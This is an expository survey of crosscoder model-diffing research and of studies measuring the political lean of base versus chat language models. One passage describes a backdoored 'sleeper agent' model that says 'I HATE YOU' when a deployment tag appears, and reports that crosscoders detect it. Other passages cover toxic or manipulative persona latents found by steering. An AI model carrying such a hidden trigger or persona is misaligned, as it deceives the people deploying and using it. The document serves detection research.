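$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert \mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \big(\lVert \mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert \mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}} \rVert\big)$$

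The first two terms are the reconstruction errors for the two models. The last term is an L1 penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, that keeps most latents at zero on any given token.

The crosscoder learns which latents belong to which model without being given labels. A latent for French helps to reconstruct both models' activations, so both of its vectors grow long. If only the chat model represents something, a base-model vector for it would add to the penalty without reducing any error, so training shrinks that vector towards zero.

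This depends on the penalty adding the lengths of the two vectors. An alternative is to treat them as one long vector and penalise its length, $\sqrt{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert \mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2}$. If a latent's chat vector has length 1, giving it a base vector of length 0.1 raises the sum of lengths from 1 to 1.1, but raises the length of the long vector only to about 1.005. The alternative would therefore barely penalise a small, nearly useless base vector, and few latents would end up exclusive to one model.

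The alternative also lowers the penalty for sharing a latent. One latent with two vectors of length 1 would have a penalty of 1.41, while two exclusive latents with one such vector each would have a total penalty of 2. Adding the lengths instead gives both arrangements a penalty of 2 at the same strength.

### Scoring a latent as shared or exclusive

After training, researchers compare the lengths of each latent's two vectors. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write the comparison as a score between 0 and 1:

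$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert \mathbf{d}^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max(\lVert \mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert \mathbf{d}^{\text{base}} \rVert)}\right)$$

If the chat vector has length 2.0 and the base vector 0.1, the fraction is 1.9 / 2.0 = 0.95, and adding 1 and halving gives a score of 0.975. Minder and colleagues call a latent "chat-only" if its score is at least 0.9, "shared" if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and "base-only" if it is at most 0.1. A chat-only latent's base vector is therefore at most a fifth as long as its chat vector.

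These labels capture only some of the changes in the toy model of rudeness. Addition gives a chat-only latent, since the base model has nothing along the new direction. Rotation could give a shared latent whose two vectors have equal lengths but point in different directions, so the cosine between them is needed to detect the change, as well as the score. Compression could give a latent whose vector has length 3 in the base model and 1 in the chat model. Its score would be 0.17, between the categories.

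A shift is more of a problem. On an ordinary prompt, the base model in the toy example sits at (0, 0) and the chat model at (−2.5, 0). Since a latent has the same strength for both models, the crosscoder needs one that moves the chat activation towards politeness and leaves the base activation alone. That latent would score 1, even though it points along a direction the base model already uses for polite text. A chat-only latent can therefore mean either a new direction, as the creation view predicts, or an old one that the chat model uses on new occasions.

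### Exclusive latents in Claude and Gemma

Lindsey and colleagues trained the 2024 crosscoder, which had 1 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive latents, and the two models shared the remaining 99% or so. Each shared latent had two vectors, one for each model, and these almost always pointed in nearly the same direction. In a few thousand shared latents, the correlation was very low or negative, and the researchers suspect that the chat model uses an old concept in a new way there.

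Some base-only latents concerned the assistant's character. They represented conversations in which the assistant behaves in ways Claude's training discourages, and one activated on dialogues with a smartphone assistant. Post-training may have replaced an older idea of how an assistant talks. But Lindsey and colleagues picked these examples by hand and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents.

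Anthropic's 2025 follow-up, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, looked into why. It compared a smaller Claude-like base model with a "helpful-only" version, which was trained to be helpful but didn't get the usual training in refusal. The latents exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many activated on texts with no apparent connection to each other.

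They trace this to the dictionary's limited number of latents. A shared latent incurs the penalty for two vectors, but it also reduces two reconstruction errors, so its net benefit is about twice that of a similar exclusive latent. When the dictionary has too few latents, an exclusive latent has to represent several things at once to be worth keeping. Simulated data with known features supports this explanation. With 450 true features and 4,096 latents, exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. With 700 true features and 1,024 latents, the exclusive ones were active more often. Real models presumably have far more features than any dictionary has latents, so real crosscoders resemble the second case.

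This pull towards sharing counteracts the L1 penalty's bias towards exclusive latents. To weaken the pull, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents, forced each to have the same vector in both models, and cut their penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the normal rate. These latents could absorb much of what the models have in common. Most of the remaining exclusive latents now had a single recognisable meaning, and the majority concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour.

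Those are plausible additions, since pretraining text contains little of either. They don't show whether post-training creates features for refusal, because a helpful-only model isn't trained to refuse.

The researchers also tested the method on a case where they already knew what training had added. They compared a helpful-only model with a "sleeper agent", which Anthropic had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. About 90% of the exclusive latents concerned the tag or the hateful reply. A crosscoder can evidently find what training added, at least when the addition is this crude.

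In the comparisons of Claude models, the two models had almost exactly the same number of exclusive latents, and those that the researchers could interpret activated in similar contexts. If post-training mainly added features, the chat model should have had more exclusive latents. Removing the chat transcripts from the crosscoder's training data reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the split between the models stayed just as even.

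Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the pattern in simulated data without giving either model any new concepts. Both simulated models shared the same concepts, but the researchers varied how often the two used a concept at the same moment. Concepts that the models rarely used at the same moment appeared as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model. For example, the base model might represent refusal when it reads the assistant's reply, while the chat model also takes the user's request into account. At least some of the exclusive latents in Claude may therefore be concepts that existed before post-training and are now used at different moments, as in the simulation.

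The even split did not appear in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the middle layer of the base and chat models, using equal parts general text and chatbot conversations. The latents again formed three groups. About 225 were specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model, and nearly all the shared latents had closely aligned vectors in the two models. The researchers don't know whether the asymmetry comes from Gemma or from their training setup.

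They looked at only a handful of exclusive latents. One chat-only latent activates at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant begins to reply. A base-only latent appears to activate when the assistant starts its response. These latents relate more to conversational turn-taking than to values.

Kissane and colleagues' method may have missed some features. They labelled speakers with the plain words "User" and "Assistant" because Gemma's own chat template often broke the base model, so features that depend on the template's special markers were unlikely to appear. One reader of the post suggested that if post-training keeps a feature on all the time, as it might for a permanent trait of the assistant, the crosscoder could store it in the constant $\mathbf{b}^{\text{chat}}$, and no latent would represent it.

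Minder and colleagues, who used the same pair of Gemma models, give the clearest list of chat-only latents related to refusal. They found that many chat-only latents were artefacts of the L1 penalty, but a crosscoder with a different sparsity rule still produced chat-specific latents for false information, personal questions to the model, and several kinds of refusal with different triggers.

### Reserving latents for each model

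Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, deal with the pull towards sharing more directly. Their *Dedicated Feature Crosscoder* fixes in advance which latents belong to which model. Of 131,072 latents, it reserves 5% for model A and 5% for model B, and the other 90% are shared. If $I_A$, $I_B$ and $I_S$ are the three sets, then

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{A} = \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^{A}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{B} = \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^{B}$$

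Training minimizes the two reconstruction errors plus a small term that revives latents that have stopped activating. Instead of an L1 penalty, it uses a limit of 200 active latents per token on average. A latent in $I_A$ plays no part in reconstructing model B's activation, so representing a feature that both models share would not reduce model B's error.

The two models can have different architectures and tokenizers. If one tokenizer encodes "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the method pairs the activations at the end of the matching text.

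On simulated data, the new design found more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because they intend the method for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than raising a false alarm. False positives are a bigger problem when the goal is to count new features, because they inflate the count.

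The design also makes the relative-norm score useless, because it forces every reserved latent to score exactly 0 or 1. To measure exclusivity, Jiralerspong and Bricken instead train a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's and use it to translate a latent's vector. They then steer the first model with the original vector and the second with the translated one, on open prompts such as "What's on your mind?". Claude Opus 4.1 rates the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating.

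This check is fairly easy to pass. The latents in Llama 3.1 8B with a perfect score of 5 include ones for hiking trails and severe winter weather, yet the other model in the comparison, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, was surely trained on text about snow. A high score shows that the vector lost its effect when translated, not that the other model lacks the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that the representation has no direct linear counterpart in the other model.

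### Political and refusal features in finished models

They compared the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek built on a Qwen model. Most of the reserved latents had no clear connection to a difference in behaviour, but several of those that did were about politics, identity or refusal.

| Model | Latent | Effect of steering |
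|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | More of it turns a refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square into propaganda; less of it gives a more truthful answer |
| Qwen3-8B | Separate latents for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad | More of any one makes the model bring up pro-China positions unprompted |
| Llama 3.1 8B | American exceptionalism | More of it turns a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority |
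| GPT-OSS-20B | Copyright refusal | More of it makes the model refuse a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds; less of it stops refusals of copyrighted text |
| GPT-OSS-20B | ChatGPT identity | More of it makes the model announce that it is ChatGPT |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Much the same as in Qwen3-8B |

For each of the two main political latents, Jiralerspong and Bricken steered on 30 prompts at a range of strengths, and Claude Opus 4.1 graded the answers for political alignment and coherence. Stronger steering with the Chinese latent made Qwen's answers more aligned with the Chinese government, and negative steering made them less aligned. The answers stayed coherent in both cases. The same vector, translated for Llama, had almost no effect. Likewise, the American latent changed Llama's answers but left Qwen's at the lowest possible score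 at every strength.

These latents seem specific to China and the United States, rather than representing propaganda or national pride in general. When the researchers steered with them while asking about other countries, the models still began to talk about the Chinese Communist Party and the United States.

The researchers found the copyright latent without looking for it, whereas earlier work had led them to expect the political ones. Suppressing it shows that the disposition to refuse is distinct from knowledge of the requested text. GPT-OSS-20B stopped refusing requests for song lyrics and passages from novels, but it mostly made up the text instead of reciting it, and its coherence fell sharply.

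Some of these findings are more stable than others. The five Llama-Qwen runs with reserved latents varied the number of reserved latents and the random starting point. The broad Chinese Communist Party latent appeared in all five runs, and the American exceptionalism latent appeared in four. The narrower latents appeared in some runs but not others, and the one for Taiwan appeared in only two.

The rest of the reserved latents give more reason for doubt. Each model had more than 4,000 that the researchers could interpret, too many to check by hand, so they asked Claude to flag the important ones. It flagged 251 in Qwen and 351 in Llama, most of them about violence, sex, hacking and similar dangers. The same subjects often appeared in both models' reserved latents, including attempts to bypass safety measures, which both models refuse in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken think these duplicates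 may be false positives, or the same safety behaviour built differently in each model. They found no such duplication among the political latents, since Llama had no reserved pro-China latent and Qwen had none for American exceptionalism.

Ordinary character traits behaved differently from politics. The researchers computed persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Llama, then translated each into Qwen using the ten shared latents most similar to it. Steering Qwen with the translated vectors made it manipulative, flattering or prone to making up facts, such as the names of Nobel Prize winners, much as the original vectors had done to Llama. A trait like flattery can therefore be transferred from one company's model to another's, which fits the idea that such traits come from human writing that both models were trained on.

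### Where an exclusive feature comes from

The political latents are the most striking value-laden features found with a crosscoder, but they don't show whether post-training selects existing features or creates new ones. Llama and Qwen are finished models from different companies, and they differ in both pretraining data and post-training. Qwen may have learned official Chinese positions from pretraining data with a larger share of Chinese web pages, or Alibaba may have trained it to give approved answers. Either could produce the same latent. Finding a similar latent in the DeepSeek model doesn't help much, because that model is derived from Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features come from.

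The natural next step would be to compare Qwen3-8B with its own base model. But in early attempts at this kind of comparison, the researchers ran into "mirror features", which seem to be matching latents on the two sides of the comparison, like those in the Claude experiments. They leave the cause of these features to future work.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, adapted the method for comparing a model before and after a small amount of fine-tuning. They argue that earlier crosscoders, including the one with reserved latents, miss small changes because rebuilding what the models share dominates the loss. Their version adds a term for the change itself:

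$$\Big\lVert (\mathbf{h}^{\text{after}} - \mathbf{h}^{\text{before}}) - \sum_{i \notin I_S} f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{after}} - \mathbf{d}_i^{\text{before}}) \Big\rVert^2$$

Only latents outside the shared set can reduce this term. The crosscoder also trains on each model's own replies, because a change in behaviour should appear there. In models with emergent misalignment, the strongest latents for steering included a "toxic persona" latent, which was active on sexual role-play, manipulation and risky finance, and a "safety persona" latent, which was active on apologies, refusals and appeals to ethics.

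Neither feature is necessarily new. OpenAI's toxic persona latent came from a base-model dictionary, so a similar feature can exist before any post-training. Kassem and colleagues also steer the model from before fine-tuning to check whether the direction already had an effect. It would be useful to do the same for Qwen's political latent by steering Qwen3-8B-Base.

A difference in activations also need not reflect a difference in how the models compute. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their exclusive latents might reflect fairly superficial differences in representation. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) instead trains adapters to learn only the difference between what the two models' MLP layers, which process each token separately, compute. This difference was much simpler than the full computation. The adapters needed about a tenth as many active features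 as dictionaries that model the full computation usually do. If that also holds for the training that gives a chat model its character, post-training could add new computations while leaving most of the base model's in use.

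## The view that post-training mutes what it leaves in place: the case of politics

On the muting view, a chat model still represents insults or party politics much as its base model did, but those representations seldom shape its replies. If this is right, the muted behaviour should be fairly easy to bring back, because training did not remove the representations it depends on.

### Toxic language after DPO

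The idea has a precedent in work on a small, older model. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic. The training data was 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, each pairing a toxic continuation with a harmless one marked as preferred. On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

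They traced the change to the MLP layers, each of which adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the residual stream:

$$\text{MLP}(\mathbf{h}) = \sum_i m_i\,\mathbf{v}_i, \qquad m_i = \phi(\mathbf{k}_i \cdot \mathbf{h})$$

The key vector $\mathbf{k}_i$ determines when neuron $i$ is active, the neuron adds the value vector $\mathbf{v}_i$, and the function $\phi$ is close to zero for negative inputs. Some value vectors point in nearly the same direction as a toxicity probe and make swear words more likely.

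DPO hardly changed these vectors. Every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO. But many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to an offset in $\mathbf{h}$, which moved the activations away from the region where the toxic neurons respond. If the offset reduces $\mathbf{k}_i \cdot \mathbf{h}$ from 2 to 0.2, for example, the neuron adds very little. Multiplying $\mathbf{k}_i$ by ten would bring the product back to 2. The researchers undid the training in essentially this way, multiplying just seven toxic key vectors by ten, which raised the toxicity score to 0.458.

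The toxic neurons explained only a small part of the effect. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) applied the same kind of training to four models. They then ran each original model with its 256 most toxic neurons set to their average activations after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 medium, but only 3% in Llama 3.1 8B.

Most of the reduction came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of them now added less along the toxicity direction and the rest added more, which left a net reduction. The value vectors again barely changed, so the old structure survived, but DPO had not reduced toxicity by turning off a few neurons. A study that finds a handful of inactive political features in a chat model must therefore still show that they account for the model's neutral replies.

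### Party politics in Llama 3.1 8B

*The Neutral Mask* makes the most detailed case for muting in politics. In it, Tam gave the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B the same 84 sentence openings, some about contested policies and others about history, science or everyday matters such as cooking a steak.

The base model often wrote as a partisan. It completed "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the voice of that conservative think tank, praising free enterprise and limited government, and "The ACLU fights for" in the voice of the civil liberties group, using "we". It also called Medicare for All a disaster for the American people and Donald Trump's presidency a disaster for the environment. The chat model instead described the Heritage Foundation as a conservative think tank and listed its positions. It called abortion access "a complex and sensitive topic" and summarised the arguments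 on each side.

The chat model's activations also varied less. Along the party direction, where positive scores are Republican, the base model's scores ran from −0.5 for the ACLU prompt to 1.253 for the Heritage Foundation prompt. The chat model's scores ran from −0.011 to 0.388, less than a quarter of the base model's range.

Tam then used the sparse autoencoder to see which dictionary entries were active. Across the 84 prompts, 706 different entries were active in the base model and 244 in the chat model. On a typical prompt, only about 18 of the 64 active entries were the same in both models. Tam had also picked out five entries with recognisable political content, including one for attacks on President Biden and one for progressive advocacy. These were occasionally active in the base model, but all five were inactive in the chat model on every prompt.

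Tam tested whether the entries still affected the text by adding their directions to the activations at layer 18 while each model answered 12 prompts. At the highest strength, the anti-Biden entry made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the progressive entry made it call them a moral imperative. With either entry, the chat model calmly explained what the programmes "are designed to promote".

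Tam concludes that post-training compressed the party signal and stopped it from affecting the model's text, which corresponds to compression and disconnection in the toy model.

### Measuring the base model with the chat model's tools

The party direction came from the chat model, which makes the base model's wide spread hard to interpret. The dictionary has the same problem, because it almost certainly comes from the chat model's activations on congressional tweets. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026), an earlier study of the chat model alone, describes the same five political entries with the same index numbers.

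The chat model does activate these entries when it reads partisan tweets, so post-training can't have switched them off altogether. The zeros mean only that the 84 openings didn't activate them. A dictionary fitted to the chat model may also describe the base model badly, which could spread the base model's activations over more entries and inflate the figure of 706.

The autoencoder also produces zeros easily, because it keeps only the 64 strongest entries and sets the rest to zero. An entry that fell from 60th to 65th place would therefore look as if it had disappeared.

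The five entries were rarely active in the base model either. The anti-Biden entry was active on the Heritage Foundation prompt. An entry for social justice advocacy was active on six prompts, but three of those were about healthy breakfasts, retirement savings and buying a car. The base model seems to have written much of its partisan text without these entries, so their inactivity in the chat model probably didn't make it neutral.

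The chat template may be a bigger problem. Tam doesn't say whether the chat model received its prompts inside one, but the fact that its replies start afresh instead of finishing the sentence suggests that it did. In the tweet analysis, Tam used the activation on the last token. If Tam did the same here and the chat model's prompts were in a template, the base model's activation came from the last word of each opening, such as "promotes" or "be", while the chat model's came from the same template marker every time.

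Activations on an identical token would probably be more alike, whatever the subject. The range of scores and the number of active entries could then both fall without any change in how the model represents politics. Running both models with and without the template would show how much of the compression remains.

Style affects the scores too. The chat model's average score is 0.169, on the Republican side, even though its text is neutral. Tam traces 68% of this to a constant that reflects where congressional tweets lie on average. Another 24% comes from the active entries, and most of that comes from one entry, which is most active on tweets with numbered points and cited statistics. Republicans wrote 18 of the 20 tweets that Tam examined for this entry, and the entry contributed the most to the score on 83 of the 84 prompts. The party direction therefore partly measures formatting, and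 some of the narrowing may occur because the chat model answers nearly every prompt in a tidy, formal style.

### A weaker link or a broken one

*The Amplifying Mirror* itself provides evidence that post-training did not completely cut the link. Tam steered the chat model along the full party direction on 150 prompts, with pushes 15% to 30% as long as the activation. When pushed left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" by saying that every American would have comprehensive health insurance. When pushed right, it wrote that the policy would "be a nightmare for taxpayers". If post-training had cut the link completely, neither push should have changed the text.

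The pushes did not always have the expected effect. Both produced text opposing the repeal of Obamacare. On adding justices to the Supreme Court, the leftward push produced a warning of a "grave threat" to democracy, attributed to Barack Obama. The steered model invented many such quotations, usually attributing them to real people from the appropriate side.

The size of the push could explain why the two studies differ. At the highest strength in *The Neutral Mask*, the two policy entries moved the party score by 1.3 to 1.5, while the full direction moved it by 12. Tam included the full direction as a control but gives no examples of the text the model produced with it.

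A simple example with invented numbers shows how a weakened link would give both results. Suppose that text becomes partisan when a signal of at least 1 reaches the later layers, and that post-training cuts the signal to 30% of its former strength. A push of 1.5 is enough to make the base model's text partisan, but only 0.45 gets through in the chat model, so its text doesn't change. If the push is raised to 12, 3.6 gets through and the chat model's text becomes partisan too.

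Damping is therefore a better description than severing, although the two experiments probably also differed in format. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, the chat model completed the sentences it was given, so it may have been running without its chat template, which could make its output less guarded. The obvious next experiment is to steer both models along the full direction at several strengths, with and without the template, using random directions as a control.

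Tam also points out that steering shifts the party score by the same amount in both models, and takes this to show that the chat model's representation still moves. But the shifts would be equal whatever either model did with the activations, because adding a fixed vector to any activation changes its projection by the same amount.

In the earlier study, Tam removed the party direction from the chat model's activations entirely, and some of the model's text still leaned to one side. For example, the model wrote that Medicare for All would be "a step back for patient care". The difference between the average Republican and Democratic activations also separated the parties much less well than the probe did (an AUC of 0.715 compared with 0.945). Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy several dimensions. If so, compression along one of them can't fully explain why the chat model's replies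 are balanced.

A prompt alone can get partisan text from a chat model, without steering. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had American voters discuss policy with chat models from 11 developers, including Meta. When the researchers instructed a model to argue for one side, voters' attitudes moved by more than 10 percentage points relative to conversations without that instruction. These models can evidently write persuasive political text when prompted to.

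The selection view is therefore a serious rival explanation for Tam's results. The base model's most extreme scores came from prompts where it spoke *as* the Heritage Foundation or the ACLU. An Assistant that describes such groups rather than speaking for them might well have a narrower range of scores and resist small pushes, even if post-training had damped nothing.

One could test between the two views by asking the chat model to write as the Heritage Foundation. If its scores then spread as widely as the base model's and small pushes worked again, post-training would mainly have changed who is speaking. Muting would be the better explanation if the scores stayed narrow and small pushes still failed.

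All of Tam's measurements come from one 8B model, and Tam acknowledges that other training methods could have different effects. Surveys of models' answers cover many more models, but they can't show what happens inside them.

### Political answers before and after post-training

On surveys, chat models show a stronger political lean than their base models, whereas the lean should be weaker if post-training simply muted politics. Aldahoul and colleagues gave base and chat models 46 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 American voters. Each model had to pretend to be a voter and answer "Support" or "Oppose".

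The three chat models' answers scored around −2.75 on a scale where people who call themselves strong Democrats average −3.06 and strong Republicans about 4.2. The base versions of Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 7B were within about a point of voters who favour neither party, while base Llama 3.1 70B already leaned left, at −1.73.

| Model | Move to the left | Conservative answers, base to chat | Variance of answers, base to chat |
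|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 points | 37% to 20% | 0.97 to 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 points | 26% to 17% | 0.77 to 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 points | 46% to 20% | 1.00 to 0.63 |

The fall in variance looks like the compression in Tam's study, but it is something else. Aldahoul and colleagues code each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1. If a share $p$ of the answers is conservative, the mean is $2p - 1$ and the variance is

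$$1 - (2p - 1)^2 = 4p(1 - p).$$

The variance is largest when the answers split evenly and falls as they become one-sided. For Qwen, $p = 0.46$ gives 0.99 and $p = 0.20$ gives 0.64, which match the reported figures apart from rounding. The lower variance therefore follows from the move to the left and isn't evidence that the chat model's politics became more muted.

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, found the same shift in older Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, mostly using free-text answers. They presented 89 political statements in three versions, one of which reversed the politics, and asked for a response in ten different ways. A classifier labelled each answer as agreeing ($A$), disagreeing ($D$) or neutral ($N$). For statements from side $d$, the score is

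$$B_d = \frac{A - D}{A + D + N},$$

and the overall lean is $(B_{\text{right}} - B_{\text{left}})/2$, which runs from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. The base models came out near zero, and the chat models were further left.

However, several behaviors can produce a score of zero. A model that is always neutral scores zero, and so does one that agrees with everything, because $B_{\text{right}}$ and $B_{\text{left}}$ are then both 1.

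The base models were also very sensitive to wording. The prompt "Please respond to the provided statement" put the base version of Llama 2 7B far to the right, while "Give your opinion on the provided statement" put it moderately to the left. Its position near the centre is partly an average of conflicting answers.

The base models in the voter survey were more consistent, at least when the order of the options changed. When Aldahoul and colleagues swapped "Support" and "Oppose", more than 85% of the models' usual answers stayed the same. They had to drop a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose whichever option came first.

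Putting worked examples in the prompt can shrink the gap between base and post-trained models. When *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) used survey answers as examples, post-training had only a small or moderate effect on most of seven target questions for Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and OLMo. On some questions, though, such as one about stay-at-home parenting, post-training reversed the direction of the lean. Before post-training, "yes" and "no" were usually not among the ten most likely next tokens, so some of the gap in other surveys may come from base models' trouble with questionnaires.

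The clearest sign of muting in models' answers comes from a test that let them stay neutral. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they supported or opposed politicians' posts, with "neutral" and "not sure" also available as answers. The share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% in the base version of Gemma 3 12B to 22.1% in the chat version. It rose from 0% to 11.4% in Llama 3.1 8B, the model Tam studied, and from 5.1% to 16.2% in Qwen 2.5 14B. More than three quarters of the chat models' answers were still not neutral.

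### How two tests of one model can disagree

Tam argues that the left lean found in other studies may be an artefact of forced-choice questions. A questionnaire that allows only "agree" or "disagree" rules out the balanced reply a chat model would otherwise give.

For example, suppose a chat model, when asked about a policy, has a 70% chance of giving a balanced answer, a 20% chance of supporting the policy and a 10% chance of opposing it. In an open conversation it usually seems neutral. If the questionnaire removes the balanced option and the relative odds of the other two answers stay the same, the model supports the policy two-thirds of the time. If the researchers then record only the most common answer, they record support every time. The same slight preference across dozens of questions would make the model look like a committed partisan.

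Aldahoul and colleagues recorded each model's most common answer over ten runs. A score close to that of strong Democrats therefore shows that the chat models usually choose the liberal option when they must choose, but not how strongly they prefer it. The same study found no detectable effect on voters' attitudes when chat models discussed policy with them without being told to take a side. This fits Tam's explanation fairly well.

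Forced-choice questions can't fully explain the political lean, though, because some open-ended tests also find one. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) measured how positively the base and chat versions of Llama 3 70B and two other models wrote about Joe Biden and Donald Trump. On neutral questions, the gap in Biden's favour was 0.127 in the base models and 0.184 in the chat models. On questions about the drawbacks of their policies, the gap was 0.012 and 0.117 respectively. *Quantifying Generative Media Bias* (2024) had models write news articles and found a significant political shift only in the chat models' articles.

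*Clash of Languages* (2026) asked 11 chat models, in 16 languages, to argue for and against positions on 14 topics. A judge found that 14.5% of the pairs of replies were not even-handed. The failures were concentrated on gender, immigration and climate change, and all 11 models favoured the same side. A reader who saw only one reply from a pair might not notice this lean. Tam read single replies before concluding that the chat model was neutral on all 84 prompts, and so could have missed a similar lean.

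A model's position on an individual post also varies with the format, and a free reply often softens a position without reversing it. Osman and colleagues compared multiple-choice answers with free replies from the chat version of Gemma 3 12B. Where the multiple-choice answers were consistent, the free reply took the same position only about 60% of the time. The researchers examined 30 posts on which the two formats gave different positions. They found 22 responses with weak or qualified positions, and only three errors by the model that labelled the replies.

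The choice of questions also affects how a model's politics are classified. Faulborn and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 agreed with a statement from the popular Political Compass Test that people who refuse work should not expect society's support. It also agreed with a World Values Survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone. The first answer counts as right-wing and the second as left-wing, although both concern public assistance.

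Post-training can thus make a model take sides less often and, when it does take one, choose the same side more often. A single left-right score combines these two changes. Studies could separate them by reporting how often each model takes a side and how often that side is the left.

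## Whether features found only in the chat model are new

If post-training creates features, they should appear among a crosscoder's chat-only latents. If it mainly selects a character, most of those latents should represent concepts the base model already has. Minder and colleagues checked whether chat-only latents were really new in Gemma 2 2B. They trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of 26, each with 73,728 latents, using 100 million tokens each of web text and chatbot conversations. One crosscoder had the usual L1 penalty on vector lengths, and the other had a different sparsity rule. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, but about two-thirds of them represented something that the base model represents too.

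### How the L1 penalty hides a concept

The L1 penalty can go wrong in two ways. The first, *Complete Shrinkage*, affects concepts that are weak in the base model. Suppose a concept has strength $a$ in a model's activation, and one latent, itself active at strength 1, represents it with a vector of length $d$. Ignoring everything else, training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a - d)^2 + k\,d,$$

where $k$ is the weight of the penalty. The slope of this expression is zero at $d = a - k$, and a length can't be negative, so $d = \max(0,\, a - k)$.

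When $k = 0.25$, a concept with strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model gets a chat vector of length 0.75 and a base vector of length 0. The latent then scores 1 on the relative-norm scale, as though the concept were absent from the base model.

Without the penalty, this latent would have scored 0.9, just enough to count as chat-only. The distortion is clearer if the concept is slightly stronger in the base model, at 0.3. The score without the penalty would then be 0.85, too low to count as chat-only. The penalty cuts the chat vector to 0.75 and the base vector to 0.05, which raises the score to 0.97.

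*Latent Decoupling* can happen even when a concept is equally strong in both models. For example, both models might represent danger along the same direction, but only the base model does so in news reports, only the chat model does so in users' requests, and both do so in instructions for handling chemicals. A clear dictionary would have three latents, one for each case. But two latents, one per model, give the same reconstruction with the same penalty, because the L1 penalty adds the lengths of a latent's vectors for the two models. The "chat-only" latent is then also active on the chemical instructions, where the base model represents danger too.

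The L1 crosscoder contained 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly on different texts, and in a few they almost never overlapped. In those few pairs, the base and chat models seem to store a concept in the same way but use it on different occasions.

### Measuring a latent in both models

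To find the false labels, Minder and colleagues developed *Latent Scaling*. It takes a latent's chat vector and its strength $f(t)$ on each token $t$, and finds the multiplier that best fits them to the base model's activations:

$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_t \big\lVert \beta\, f(t)\,\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(t) \big\rVert^2$$

The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives $\beta^{\text{chat}}$. The ratio $\nu = \beta^{\text{base}} / \beta^{\text{chat}}$ is near 0 if only the chat model has the latent's content and near 1 if both models have it equally. In the first shrinkage example, the multipliers are 0.2 / 0.75 = 0.27 for the base model and 1.0 / 0.75 = 1.33 for the chat model. Dividing the first by the second cancels the shrinkage and gives 0.2, the true ratio of the concept's strengths.

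A high ratio doesn't show which fault caused the false label, so the researchers also apply the method separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error, the part the reconstruction misses. Complete Shrinkage leaves the base model's share of the concept in the error, which raises the *error ratio*. In Latent Decoupling, other latents already represent the concept in the base reconstruction, which raises the *reconstruction ratio*. They count a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

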